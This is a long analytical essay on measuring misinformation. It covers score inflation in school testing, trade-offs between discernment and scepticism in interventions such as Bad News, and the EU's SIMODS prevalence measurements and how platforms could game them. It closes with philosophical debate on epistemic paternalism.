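The best evidence comes from American schools, where states and districts have attached rewards and penalties to test scores for decades. Daniel Koretz and colleagues (1991) studied a large district that replaced one commercial test with another in the 1980s. Third-graders' average maths score fell by about half a school year in the first year of the new test, then recovered over the next few years as teachers got used to it. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a school year lower than earlier pupils had when that test still counted. Teachers had apparently prepared pupils for whichever test was in use, so the recovery was mostly what Koretz calls score inflation.

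Stephen Klein and colleagues (2000) found the same problem in Texas. They compared the test the state used to rate its schools with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to a sample of pupils, with no consequences for schools. Gains on the state test in the mid-1990s were several times as large as those on the national test. The gap between white pupils and Black and Hispanic pupils also shrank fast on the state test, but grew slightly on the national one. Score inflation can therefore hide which groups are falling behind as well as exaggerate the average.

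Some teachers cheated. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) searched Chicago's test results for classrooms where scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where many pupils gave the same unlikely string of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that cheating became more common when more depended on the scores. When Chicago retested some of the suspected classrooms under supervision, their scores fell by about a full grade level. Classrooms that had improved a lot without suspicious answers kept most of their gains.

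A ministry would find it harder to cheat on a public survey, because it wouldn't know which 2,000 adults interviewers would call. It would have to coach the whole country, which is practical only if the questions are few and predictable. Coaching would do some good, since people would end up believing the correct answers to the survey questions, but the score would no longer show how accurate their beliefs were about anything else.

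### Tests that reward doubt

A worse problem arises if the survey measures only how many falsehoods people reject, because the score can rise while their beliefs become less accurate. Suppose a training course reduces the share of false claims that people accept from 30% to 20%, and the share of true claims they accept from 60% to 57%. The table shows how many claims they would judge correctly for different mixes of true and false claims.

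| | Only false claims | Half true, half false | 95% true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 70% | 65% | 60.5% |
| After the course | 80% | 68.5% | 58.15% |
| Someone who rejects everything | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| Someone who accepts everything | 0% | 50% | 95% |

A test with only false claims shows a gain of 10 points. But if 95% of the news people see is true, the course adds 0.5 points to their accuracy by making them reject more falsehoods and subtracts 2.85 by making them reject more truths, a net loss of 2.35 points. The course helps only if more than about 23% of the claims they meet are false. That could be true of some group chats, but probably not of most people's news. Because most claims in Truth Quest were false, a government could also have raised its citizens' scores on it by teaching them to doubt everything.

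Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend testing people on both true and false claims and using discernment as the main outcome. They also want researchers to report results for each kind separately, because a course that makes people believe more of everything can raise discernment as much as one that makes them believe less. In the example, discernment rises from 30 to 37 even though the course makes people less accurate about ordinary news. Guay and colleagues accept that researchers might give true claims more weight because true claims are more common, provided they choose the weights before the experiment.

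Real interventions can have this side effect. In 2022, researchers showed mock Facebook posts to 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Some saw fact-checks, some saw tips for judging news, and some saw news coverage about misinformation. Each came in a standard version and one redesigned to cause less distrust. Everyone then rated three true claims and two false ones.

In the United States, five of the six versions reduced belief in the false claims, by 0.14 to 0.37 points on a four-point scale, but four of the six also reduced belief in the true claims, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. In Poland, the fact-checks reduced belief in the false claims, and four of the six versions reduced belief in the true ones. None had a significant effect in Hong Kong. The redesigned versions did no better than the standard ones, and only the American fact-checks improved discernment.

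Even one of those fact-checks, which named whoever had made the false claim, might do more harm than good if 95% of news is true. It lowered belief in false claims by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11. Weighted by how often people meet each kind, the drop for true claims is nearly six times the drop for false ones. The effects had disappeared when the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, so a single fact-check probably does little lasting harm. A permanent campaign might do more, especially since Pfänder and Altay found that people already lean towards doubt.

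### Inoculation games

*Bad News* is a free online game in which players build a following by spreading fake news. Its designers hope that players who have used tricks such as impersonating experts will recognise them later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, to separate the games' effect on discernment from their effect on scepticism bias.

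Players in these studies rated news items before and after the game, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. For each point on the scale, the researchers calculated the share of true items and the share of false items that got at least that rating. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve. The area under it is the chance that a player rates a random true item above a random false one, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 means the player does no better than guessing, and an area of 1 means she always rates the true item higher.

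In the largest study, with 13,564 players, the area rose from 0.88 to 0.91. But nearly everyone already knew the true items, such as that Donald Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border. These items had an average rating of 6.1 before the game, so players were unlikely to start doubting them. In a smaller study, where the true items were as obscure as the false ones, the area barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.75, and players became more sceptical of both. The researchers who ran the smaller study had left the true items out of their analysis and reported a success.

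Four teams of students at a Canadian university then repeated the smaller study with more true items (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023, *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*). Among 180 players, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true tweets by 0.51.

More recent evidence suggests otherwise. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments on games and videos, with 37,025 participants, and found that both improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more sceptical in general. Both sides have a stake in the result, since one of the researchers, Sander van der Linden, helped to create *Bad News*, and the game's main critics work together at Southampton.

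The two sides' findings about ability may be compatible. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham) lists the earlier results, and most of the improvements are smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. Single experiments often miss effects that small, but combining many experiments can reveal them. The disagreement about scepticism is harder to explain. Some control groups also became more sceptical just from rating items a second time, but in the Canadian experiments the shift was much larger among people who had played *Bad News* than among those who had played Tetris.

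The biggest improvement on the list, 0.45 standard deviations, comes from a study of 1,002 people in India. Everyone judged the same set of headlines before the game and the same different set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues reversed the order of the two sets for about half of 150 Indian participants and found no significant improvement. An institution that chose its own questions could deliberately produce a similar gain by making the later ones easier.

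Telling players which of their headline ratings were right seems to reduce the damage to belief in true news. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024), some players rated headlines after the game and received this feedback. The paper's supplement, *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment for Gamified Misinformation Interventions*, gives average reliability ratings from 2,558 players of *Bad News*.

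| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| False news, before and after | 2.80 to 2.45 | 2.69 to 2.51 |
| Real news, before and after | 5.37 to 5.11 | 5.33 to 5.50 |
| Difference, before and after | 2.57 to 2.66 | 2.63 to 2.98 |

The game without feedback lowered ratings of false news by 0.35 points, compared with 0.18 for the game with feedback, so it would look better to someone who measured only false news. But it also made players trust real news less, whereas players who got feedback came to trust it more. The researchers did not assign these players at random, and the improvement was only 0.06 standard deviations when measured by the area under the curve. In two smaller randomized experiments, Leder and colleagues found that feedback improved accuracy on both real and false news a week later.

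### The global information score

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, propose a measure that takes account of how common true and false news are:

global information score = 100 × (reliable items accepted − misinformation accepted) / all items

They assume that 5% of news is misinformation, and that people accept 60% of reliable items and 30% of misinformation. The score is then 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 30, or 55.5. The training course in the earlier example would lower it by 2.35 points.

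In the simulation, getting people to reject all misinformation raises the score about as much as getting them to accept one percentage point more of the reliable news. The formula gives about 1.6 percentage points instead, because rejecting all misinformation adds 1.5 points to the score and each extra percentage point of reliable news accepted adds 0.95.

Most of the gap comes from how the simulation assigns acceptance rates. It draws each person's rate from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, cut off at 0% and 100%. When the researchers set the centre of the curve to zero, the cut-off removes its lower half, so the simulated people still accept about 8% of misinformation on average. The table compares the paper's claims with the break-even points the formula gives, with and without the cut-off.

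| Scenario | Claimed break-even | Without cut-off | With cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | about 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| People start by accepting 90% of misinformation | about 4 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| 10% of news is misinformation | less than 3 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The cut-off fits the claims in the last two rows and leaves a difference of less than 0.2 points in the first row. That difference could be due to chance, because each result is an average of only ten runs of 1,000 simulated people.

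The correction hardly affects the argument for spending more effort on trust in reliable news, since 1.6 percentage points is still a small change. The argument depends much more on the assumption that all items matter equally. Acerbi and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a true item could counter any false one, so believing the true item should do as much good as believing the false one does harm. They add that much misinformation seems to have little effect on what people do.

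The defence shows that a false claim about a vaccine matters as much as its correction, but not that the false claim matters only as much as a typical reliable news item, which might be a football result. If accepting a false item did ten times as much harm as accepting a typical reliable item did good, the acceptance rate for reliable news would have to rise by about 16 percentage points to do as much good as rejecting all misinformation.

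In *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions*, Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2023) imagine a source that is right 90% of the time and otherwise spreads misinformation about a minority group. If a campaign raised acceptance of everything from this source from 20% to 60%, the global information score for its news would rise by 32 points, but the campaign could also lead to violence against the minority.

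The score would be a dangerous target even if every item mattered equally. Someone who believes everything scores 90, close to the maximum of 95 and far above the 55.5 scored by the people in the simulation. A ministry paid to raise the score could earn a lot by telling people to believe whatever they read.

### Safeguards and their limits

Using equal numbers of true and false claims prevents people from scoring above 50% by accepting or rejecting everything. Weighting the claims by how common they are in real news gives a better estimate of whether a course does more good than harm, but it rewards credulity. Publishing the results for true and false claims separately makes either kind of manipulation easier to spot. The true claims also need to be about as unfamiliar as the false ones, or general scepticism won't show up in the results.

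Discernment isn't a complete safeguard either. Higham and his colleagues warn that differences in average ratings can create the appearance of better discernment, and differences in acceptance rates have a similar weakness. Suppose people accept 93% of true claims and 69% of false ones, then become harder to convince and accept only 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones. Their discernment rises from 24 to 38 points. But if the plausibility of true and false claims follows two bell curves of equal width, the same ability could produce both sets of figures. In both cases, people would find a random true claim more plausible than a random false one 76% of the time. On news that is 95% true, their accuracy would fall from 90% to 69%. The area under the curve would correctly show no improvement in ability but would miss this fall, so a survey should report both the area and accuracy.

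A secret question bank makes coaching less effective. If a survey draws 50 questions at random from a bank of 2,000, a ministry that learned 100 of them and taught everyone the answers could expect to raise the score by at most 5 points. With a fixed quiz of 50 questions, it could bring everyone to 100%. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair and the official answers correct. The survey's organisers could publish questions after using them, but then they couldn't reuse those questions to track changes over time. Publishing only the questions retired after each round is a reasonable compromise. A ministry could still work out which subjects the survey covers and neglect the rest.

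Proper scores can detect doubt that true-or-false answers miss. If a course lowers someone's credence in true claims from 0.8 to 0.6, she will still mark them all as true, but her Brier penalty will rise from 0.04 to 0.16. Proper scores still don't prevent an institution from choosing easy questions, or from teaching the answers, since a coached respondent sincerely believes what she has learned.

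An institution should therefore have no part in running a survey that is used to judge it. Formal independence may not be enough, because governments can pressure statisticians. In 2007 Argentina's government removed the official in charge of the consumer price index, and for years afterwards the published inflation rate was far below independent estimates. Governments would be at least as tempted to interfere with a survey of public beliefs, since it could show that voters were misinformed about the government's record.

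The most useful safeguard is probably a second survey that nobody has a reason to manipulate, like the national test in Texas. A separate office could run it with different questions and attach no money to the result. If the score rose by 8 points on the survey that determined funding and by 2 points on the other, most of the 8-point gain would probably be inflation. With about 2,000 respondents in each round of each survey, a difference of less than about 4 points between the two gains could easily be due to chance.

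## Misinformation prevalence as a target

Governments don't yet reward broadcasters or platforms for the accuracy of the public's beliefs, but the European Union has begun to track misinformation prevalence, the share of content in a defined sample that fact-checkers judge false or misleading. Prevalence is easier to measure than the accuracy of beliefs, but it only covers what people see.

### How SIMODS measures it

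The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback leads SIMODS, a project that has measured misinformation prevalence twice on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, published in September 2025, covers spring 2025. Its *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, published in March 2026, covers October 2025.

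The researchers search for posts with about 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half the keywords are neutral, such as "migrants". The rest are either ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". After an AI model has filtered out irrelevant posts, the researchers draw a random sample of 500 posts per platform and country, weighted by views. A video with a million views is 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000. Fact-checkers then label each post, and the researchers calculate

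prevalence = false / (false + credible + unverifiable)

"False" covers verifiably false or misleading claims that may cause public harm. "Unverifiable" posts are mostly opinions. The formula leaves out abusive posts and "borderline" ones, which support a misleading story without stating an outright falsehood.

| | Spring 2025 (95% interval) | October 2025 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.2% (17.7 to 22.6) | 25.0% (22.6 to 27.5) |
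| Facebook | 13.4% (11.5 to 15.4) | 14.9% (13.2 to 16.8) |
| YouTube | 8.5% (6.9 to 10.2) | 12.3% (10.6 to 13.9) |
| X | 10.6% (9.0 to 12.2) | 10.6% (9.0 to 12.2) |
| Instagram | 8.0% (6.4 to 9.4) | 7.7% (6.5 to 9.2) |
| LinkedIn | 2.3% (1.3 to 3.2) | 1.0% (0.5 to 1.5) |

The intervals account for chance in which posts were sampled and for disagreement between fact-checkers. A second fact-checker independently labelled a fifth of the posts and agreed with the first on 87.5% of them in the spring and 85% in October. Many of the disagreements did not affect prevalence. In October, 138 of them were about whether a post was credible or unverifiable, and both labels count the same way.

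The intervals don't account for the choice of keywords. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the spring data in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* and found that this choice can add more uncertainty than the sampling of posts does. For example, suppose 5% of the posts found with neutral keywords are false, compared with 35% of those found with the other keywords. The estimated prevalence is then 20% if each kind of keyword supplies half the sample, but 12.5% if the neutral ones supply three-quarters.

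The selection rules also bias the sample towards false posts. Fact-checkers dropped an ambiguous or misinformation-related keyword if its first 20 search results contained no viral misinformation. An earlier pilot by the company TrustLab had measured only "discoverability", the share of false posts among search results for disinformation-related keywords. Science Feedback objects that this measures what people find when they search for such content, not what they come across. SIMODS gets closer to measuring what people come across by weighting by views and adding neutral keywords, but its figures still describe topics and search terms that the researchers chose partly because they attract falsehoods.

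This makes some comparisons doubtful. LinkedIn was the only platform to supply a random sample of its posts, so its score may be low partly because those posts weren't found through keyword searches. The researchers changed their methods most for TikTok and YouTube, the two platforms where prevalence clearly rose. In the spring they accepted videos from any time in 2025 and relied mainly on simulated searches. In October they accepted only videos published since July and added data from the platforms' own research tools. The rise may be real, but these changes could explain some of it.

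### From 25% to 0.15%

Other research makes misinformation look extremely rare. *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020) combined data on Americans' television, computer and phone use, and found that fake news made up 0.15% of the average American's media diet, which includes films, gaming and social media (New Scientist, *There probably isn’t as much fake news in the media*). News of any kind made up at most 14.2% of that diet, so fake news was about 1% of news.

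Much of the gap between 25% and 0.15% can come from using different denominators. Suppose someone spends eight hours a day with media of all kinds, including 40 minutes on TikTok. Three of those 40 minutes go to videos about the five SIMODS topics, and a quarter of that time, 45 seconds, goes to false videos, which is about 0.15% of the eight hours.

| 45 seconds as a share of | Prevalence |
|---|---|
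| TikTok videos on the five topics | 25% |
| All TikTok videos | 1.9% |
| All media | 0.16% |

Both headline figures could therefore describe the same person. Even SIMODS's existing labels can produce very different figures, depending on which posts are counted. In October, false posts were 25% of the TikTok posts that the formula counts, about 19% of all relevant posts (including abusive and borderline ones), and about 44% of the posts that fact-checkers could label either false or credible.

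The two studies also define misinformation differently. Allen and colleagues looked for falsehoods presented as legitimate news and classified whole publishers instead of individual stories. They would not count a TikTok video claiming that essential oils cure cancer, but it would count as false in SIMODS. Health claims like this made up 43% of the false posts in October. The studies also cover different countries and were done years apart, so nobody can work out exactly how much of the gap each difference explains.

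The 0.15% figure is good evidence that fake news doesn't dominate what Americans see, but it doesn't show that fake news is harmless. Even 45 seconds of it a day could matter a great deal to someone who hears about vaccines nowhere else. The figure is also an average, so it can hide a small group of people who see far more.

### What the European Union does with the number

The EU's code on disinformation began in 2018 as a voluntary agreement with technology companies. In February 2025 the European Commission and a board of national regulators made it part of the framework of the Digital Services Act, with effect from 1 July 2025. The Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create for elections, public debate and public security. Signing the code is still voluntary, but auditors now check whether signatories keep their commitments,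 and the Commission can use the code as a benchmark when judging whether a platform has obeyed the Act.

The Commission also wanted indicators of whether the code was working. The European Digital Media Observatory, a network of researchers and fact-checkers, proposed several, including prevalence. Platforms' own reports are a poor substitute for these indicators. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite research showing that, in the transparency reports the Act requires, 40% of the actions platforms reported had an unclear geographical scope and 68% had no measure of their results.

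The EU has set no maximum for prevalence, so TikTok doesn't break the law just by scoring 25%. Science Feedback wants the Commission to use prevalence as a formal benchmark of compliance. The Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, so platforms would then have a strong reason to lower their measured prevalence, and Goodhart's law would apply to it as it does to test scores.

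### How the number can fall

Suppose fact-checkers review 100 posts and rate 25 as false and 75 as credible or unverifiable. Prevalence is 25%. The table shows the new prevalence if ten of the false posts change or disappear.

| What happens to ten of the false posts | Prevalence |
|---|---|
| Nobody writes them, so nobody sees them | 15/90 = 16.7% |
| Their authors turn the claims into insinuations, which fact-checkers label borderline | 15/90 = 16.7% |
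| Their authors share them in private groups instead | 15/90 = 16.7% |
| The platform deletes them after people have seen them but before fact-checkers label them | 15/90 = 16.7% |
| Their authors rewrite them as opinions, which fact-checkers label unverifiable | 15/100 = 15% |

Only the first change clearly helps the public. In the second, an author might replace "the vaccine causes infertility" with "why are so many vaccinated women struggling to conceive?" Readers could easily draw the same conclusion, but the post would no longer count as misinformation. A platform could also leave every false post in place and recommend more commentary. If people saw 25 more opinion posts, prevalence would fall to 25/125, or 20%, but they would still see as many falsehoods.

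Counting borderline posts along with false ones would keep the rate at 25% in the second case. SIMODS also publishes this broader figure, which was 40.5% for TikTok in October. But borderline posts may contain nothing untrue, so a regulator who punished platforms for them would push those platforms to suppress accurate statements because of what readers might infer.

### What platforms and users have actually done

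The best-documented problem is restricted access to data. In December 2024 the SIMODS researchers asked all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language. Only LinkedIn provided one. TikTok and YouTube eventually let the researchers search their data instead. X refused in January 2025, saying the project didn't qualify under the Act, and had not answered the researchers' appeal by February 2026. For Facebook, the researchers used a Meta service whose downloadable data covers only pages with at least 15,000 followers and verified profiles with at least 25,000.

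These restrictions make prevalence harder to measure, but they don't prove that any company was trying to lower its score. Companies may also want to avoid the cost, or worry about privacy. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to data.

Facebook held back one embarrassing measure, a report on its most-viewed posts from the first three months of 2021. The most-viewed link was a newspaper story about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Facebook published the report after the *New York Times* revealed in August 2021 that the company had shelved it.

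Users have also disguised what they post. In 2022 the BBC found large Facebook groups whose members wrote a carrot emoji in place of the word "vaccine" to evade automated moderation. A keyword search for "vaccine" would also miss their posts, even though they weren't trying to improve Facebook's prevalence figures.

The other changes in the table are hypothetical ways to game the measure. Neither SIMODS report describes a platform encouraging insinuation or moving falsehoods into private groups to improve its score. But platforms have had little reason to do so while the score has no legal consequences, so the lack of such cases is weak evidence of what would happen if it became a formal target.

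### Labels that follow official opinion

Prevalence can also change because authorities change their minds. In February 2021, after consulting health bodies including the World Health Organization, Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped on 26 May, citing the advice of public health experts and continuing investigations into the origin of the virus. On the same day, President Biden announced that he had told American intelligence agencies to examine whether the virus had come from an infected animal or a laboratory accident.

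No decisive evidence had appeared between February and May, but officials and prominent scientists had begun to take the possibility of a laboratory origin more seriously. Facebook's rule was also broader than the evidence justified. A virus can escape from a laboratory without anyone having made it, but people arguing for an accidental leak could reasonably have feared that moderators would ignore the distinction. When the intelligence agencies reported in August, they still disagreed about whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory.

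If ten of the 25 false posts in the example had made this claim, and fact-checkers had moved them from "false" to "unverifiable" in May, prevalence would have fallen from 25% to 15%, even though people would have seen the same posts and held the same beliefs. SIMODS can reduce this problem by labelling claims unverifiable while the evidence is unsettled and, as with survey answers, by re-marking old samples later. But fact-checkers would have to recognise that a question is unsettled, which is hardest when official bodies speak confidently.

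### True stories that mislead

The story about the doctor shows a more serious limitation. It was factually accurate, so fact-checkers had no reason to flag it, but it could easily leave readers with an exaggerated idea of the vaccine's dangers.

In 2024 Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published an estimate of how much stories like this mattered. They used experiments to measure how headlines about vaccines changed people's willingness to be vaccinated, and found that the best predictor of harm was how strongly a story implied that vaccines were a risk to health. They then predicted the effect of thousands of links shared on Facebook in early 2021 and multiplied each effect by the number of views:

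impact = views × effect per view

Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports that unflagged stories that encouraged doubt about vaccines had 46 times the impact of falsehoods flagged by fact-checkers. The unflagged stories were less persuasive per view, but far more people saw them (MIT Sloan, 2024). If a flagged falsehood was twice as persuasive per view, for example, the unflagged stories would have needed 92 times as many views to have 46 times the impact.

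The size of the effect on actual vaccination is uncertain. An exploratory calculation suggested that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without the unflagged stories, but this was based on people's stated intentions rather than their behavior. People also pay more attention to a headline in an experiment than to one they scroll past. The comparison between flagged and unflagged stories is more trustworthy than the total for either, because these errors probably affect both similarly.

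EurekAlert!, a news service for research, notes that fact-checkers had curbed the impact of the obvious falsehoods by flagging them. Without the flags, more people might have seen and believed them, so the result doesn't show that flagging is pointless.

A misleading but accurate story can improve a prevalence score. If fact-checkers label the story credible, its views count only in the denominator. Adding 25 such views to the original 100 would lower prevalence from 25% to 20%, even if those views made people's beliefs about vaccines less accurate. If fact-checkers label the story borderline, its views don't count at all. Science Feedback cites this kind of evidence as a reason for having a borderline category, but its main prevalence figure excludes it.

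### Why measure prevalence anyway

Prevalence is a poor measure of how accurate the public's beliefs are, but it can be a reasonable measure of how platforms behave. A platform decides what to recommend but can't control what its users conclude. Penalising TikTok for mistaken beliefs about cancer that its users already held would be unfair, but regulators can reasonably ask how often it recommends videos promoting lemons or essential oils as cures.

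Measuring the prevalence of misinformation can also help locate problems. In October, fact-checkers found AI-generated images or video in 24% of false posts on TikTok, and health was the most common subject of these posts. A survey of beliefs would be unlikely to reveal that people were getting medical advice from invented doctors. If platforms stop flagging falsehoods, regular measurement could detect a rise in the misinformation people see before it has much effect on their beliefs.

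A prevalence figure would be much harder to manipulate if it came from a random sample of everything public on the platform. Science Feedback recommends that platforms supply such samples, include posts that they later edited or deleted, and record how they drew the sample so that auditors can reproduce it. Regulators could also choose the sampling dates afterwards, so that a platform couldn't change its recommendations just while researchers were collecting data. They should publish the number of posts with each label, because a fall in false posts probably isn't progress if borderline posts rise by the same amount.

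Other indicators can show changes that prevalence does not. On X, prevalence was 10.6% in both measurements, but accounts that repeatedly shared misinformation went from getting about 4 times as many interactions per post and follower as credible accounts to about 10 times as many. Neither figure measures what people believed, so regulators would still need to survey the platform's users. If TikTok's prevalence fell from 25% to 15% while its users remained just as likely to think that essential oils cure cancer, regulators should find out whether the videos had moved, been reworded or never had much influence.

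## When it is justified to improve other people's beliefs without asking

A platform that stops recommending videos about essential oils as a cure for cancer may make its users' beliefs more accurate, but it rarely asks them first. Philosophers call this epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with someone's inquiry without their consent in order to improve their beliefs. Legislators who pass a seat-belt law also act for people's own good, but they are trying to change behavior rather than beliefs.

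### Testing the definition

Goldman started the modern debate with a 1991 article. His main example was a judge who doesn't let a jury hear about the defendant's previous convictions. The judge clearly interferes with the jurors' inquiry without asking them, but it is less clear that she does it for their sake. Jackson points out in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?* that judges mainly want the guilty convicted and the innocent freed. If false beliefs somehow led to fairer verdicts, a judge would have little reason to correct them.

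Jackson finds the same mixture of motives in most of Goldman's other examples. Schools deny drug dealers equal time in health classes mostly because they want pupils to stay off drugs. If epistemic paternalism requires caring only about beliefs, it hardly exists outside lessons on abstract subjects such as quantum mechanics. It seems more useful to allow mixed motives, since nearly every policy has several, and then ask whether the benefit to people's own beliefs would be enough to justify the interference.

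Goldman discussed only withholding evidence, but people can also interfere by supplying it. A doctor might tell a patient a diagnosis that she asked not to hear, or describe the treatments in an order that makes one of them more appealing. But a definition of interference that counts every influence is too broad. Someone who writes a philosophy book changes the inquiries of readers who never agreed to its being written, and a talkative neighbour tells people things they didn't ask about. Jackson therefore suggests that the interference must be intentional and significant, though she admits that "significant" needs more explanation.

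In ordinary conversation, someone who says it is ten past three when it is nine minutes past has simplified the truth for the listener's benefit without asking. The philosopher Fabien Medvecky concludes from such cases that epistemic paternalism is everywhere and usually harmless. Kitsik (2022), in *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering*, instead identifies a kind that needs justification, in which someone deliberately uses assumptions about how people think to shape their beliefs. This is objectionable because those people could reasonably feel that they had lost control of their own minds, which nobody could reasonably feel about a rounded time.

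| | Interference | Consent | For the person's own beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge withholds previous convictions | Strong | Jurors accept the role but can't refuse the rule | Partly, but mostly for a just verdict |
| A school leaves creationism out of biology | Strong, since pupils must attend | Schools seldom ask pupils | Largely |
| A platform ranks false health videos lower | Mild but hard to notice | At most, users accept general terms | Partly |
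| A friend rounds the time | Trivial | Nobody would think to ask | Yes |

### Protecting someone else

Interfering with one person's beliefs to protect another needs a different justification. *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good* (Croce, 2020) gives an example in which Kate and Jerry are choosing applicants for a job. Jerry is biased against women without realising it, so Kate gives him CVs with the personal details removed. If she does this to improve Jerry's judgement, she is being paternalistic. But she could also do it because the applicants have a right to a fair assessment, and then she doesn't need to claim it is good for Jerry.

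The rule limiting what jurors hear about a defendant's previous convictions similarly protects the defendant, and a government that restricts false claims about a contagious disease may be protecting the people whom believers would infect. These arguments require evidence that the false beliefs cause harm, but not that anyone's beliefs will improve. They can also justify withholding true information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.

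We can separate the two justifications by imagining a mistaken belief that could hurt only the person who holds it. An adult who rubs essential oils on a tumour instead of seeing a doctor mostly harms herself, so a platform that hides videos about this treatment from her must justify doing so largely on paternalistic grounds.

### Goldman's argument from the courtroom

Goldman began with the principle that someone who has evidence relevant to a question another person is trying to answer, and would lose nothing by sharing it, should share it, at least if finding the truth is all that matters. His theorem with Shaked seems to support this, but it applies only to people who know how much weight the evidence deserves. Courts exclude evidence of previous convictions partly because they expect jurors to give it too much weight.

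Suppose the other evidence makes a defendant 50% likely to be guilty, and a previous conviction should raise this to 60%. The table gives the Brier penalty that someone who weighed everything correctly would expect the jurors to receive.

| | Jurors' credence in guilt | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The judge withholds the conviction | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Jurors hear about it and weigh it correctly | 0.6 | 0.24 |
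| Jurors hear about it and overreact | 0.9 | 0.33 |

Withholding the conviction makes jurors more accurate if hearing about it would push them above 0.7. If they would overreact only slightly, for example to 0.65, the judge should tell them. Withholding evidence can therefore bring people closer to the truth, but whether it does in a particular case depends on how badly they would misjudge the evidence.

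This also explains how Goldman could defend excluding evidence from jury trials and still prefer civil-law courts, which exclude less. Trained judges may need less protection from their own mistakes than jurors do. He added that anyone who controls what others hear should be an expert, and that we should consider how much power they have, how far their control extends and what rights citizens have.

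### Why people won't correct themselves

Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) argues in *Epistemic Paternalism* that offering people optional help with their reasoning often won't work. People are biased but also overestimate their own reasoning, so they think that others need advice and reasoning aids but they don't. A doctor who overrates her own diagnoses, for example, will see little reason to use a statistical model that would improve them. A health department might have to require the model because the doctors who need it most are the least likely to choose it.

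The fact that people would refuse help isn't enough to justify forcing it on them. Croce's *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority* describes two conditions that Ahlstrom-Vij thinks are together enough to justify interference. The burden-of-proof condition requires those who want to interfere to show, from the available evidence, that "it is highly likely that everyone does or will benefit" compared with the alternatives. The alignment condition requires that their other reasons, such as moral or practical ones, either support the interference or don't count against it.

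Because the burden-of-proof condition covers everyone, a policy can fail it by making a few people less accurate. Suppose a campaign makes 950 of a town's thousand residents more accurate and 50 less accurate. The town's average accuracy will probably rise, but the campaign fails the condition if officials could have predicted the losses. Ahlstrom-Vij therefore requires more than evidence that a policy increases collective truth, even though he accepts Goldman's view that accuracy is what matters.

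The alignment condition seems too strict. Croce imagines a man who donates bone marrow despite a medical risk and asks his doctor not to tell him about any side effects. The operation goes well, and the doctor realises that the man will worry endlessly if he isn't told. His request is a reason to stay silent, so the condition isn't met, but telling him the good news seems justified. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts a few exceptions like this. The philosopher Emma Bullock thinks the problem is much bigger, because any interference gives the person a reason to object.

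Ahlstrom-Vij's premise that nearly everyone overrates their own reasoning also applies to the people who would interfere. If the premise is true, health officials and platform executives will be too confident that they know which evidence would mislead the public. This is a good reason to have someone else check whether they have met the burden of proof.

### The right to make up one's own mind

In 1972 the philosopher Thomas Scanlon argued that people who regard themselves as autonomous couldn't let the state protect them from false beliefs by deciding which arguments they may hear. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that Scanlon's argument is about governments that silence their citizens, and that many paternalistic practices are very different and can help people reach informed beliefs. This is a reasonable defence of the rules of evidence but a weaker defence of deleting posts, since a government that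 orders a platform to delete them is silencing citizens.

Bullock's objection is a dilemma about why accurate beliefs would justify interference. If the reason is that they improve people's lives, then epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism, and it should sometimes make people less accurate, for example by encouraging comforting illusions about themselves. If the reason is that accurate beliefs are valuable in themselves, it is hard to see why a few more of them should outweigh a person's right to control her own mind. Playing physics lectures to someone while she sleeps, without asking her, would be wrong even if she woke up knowing more physics.

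Croce accepts that accurate beliefs have their own value and argues that they can sometimes outweigh this right, because autonomy requires good judgement and the ability to make rational choices as well as being left alone. In his main example, Sarah grew up in a village where everyone believes conspiracy theories about the CIA. She has asked her new friend Mary not to discuss the subject, but Mary invites her to dinner and shows her evidence against the theories, along with articles about how isolated communities sustain such beliefs. Croce thinks Mary is justified, even if Sarah ends up unhappier, because Sarah can now choose more freely how to live, a freedom the sleeping physics student does not gain.

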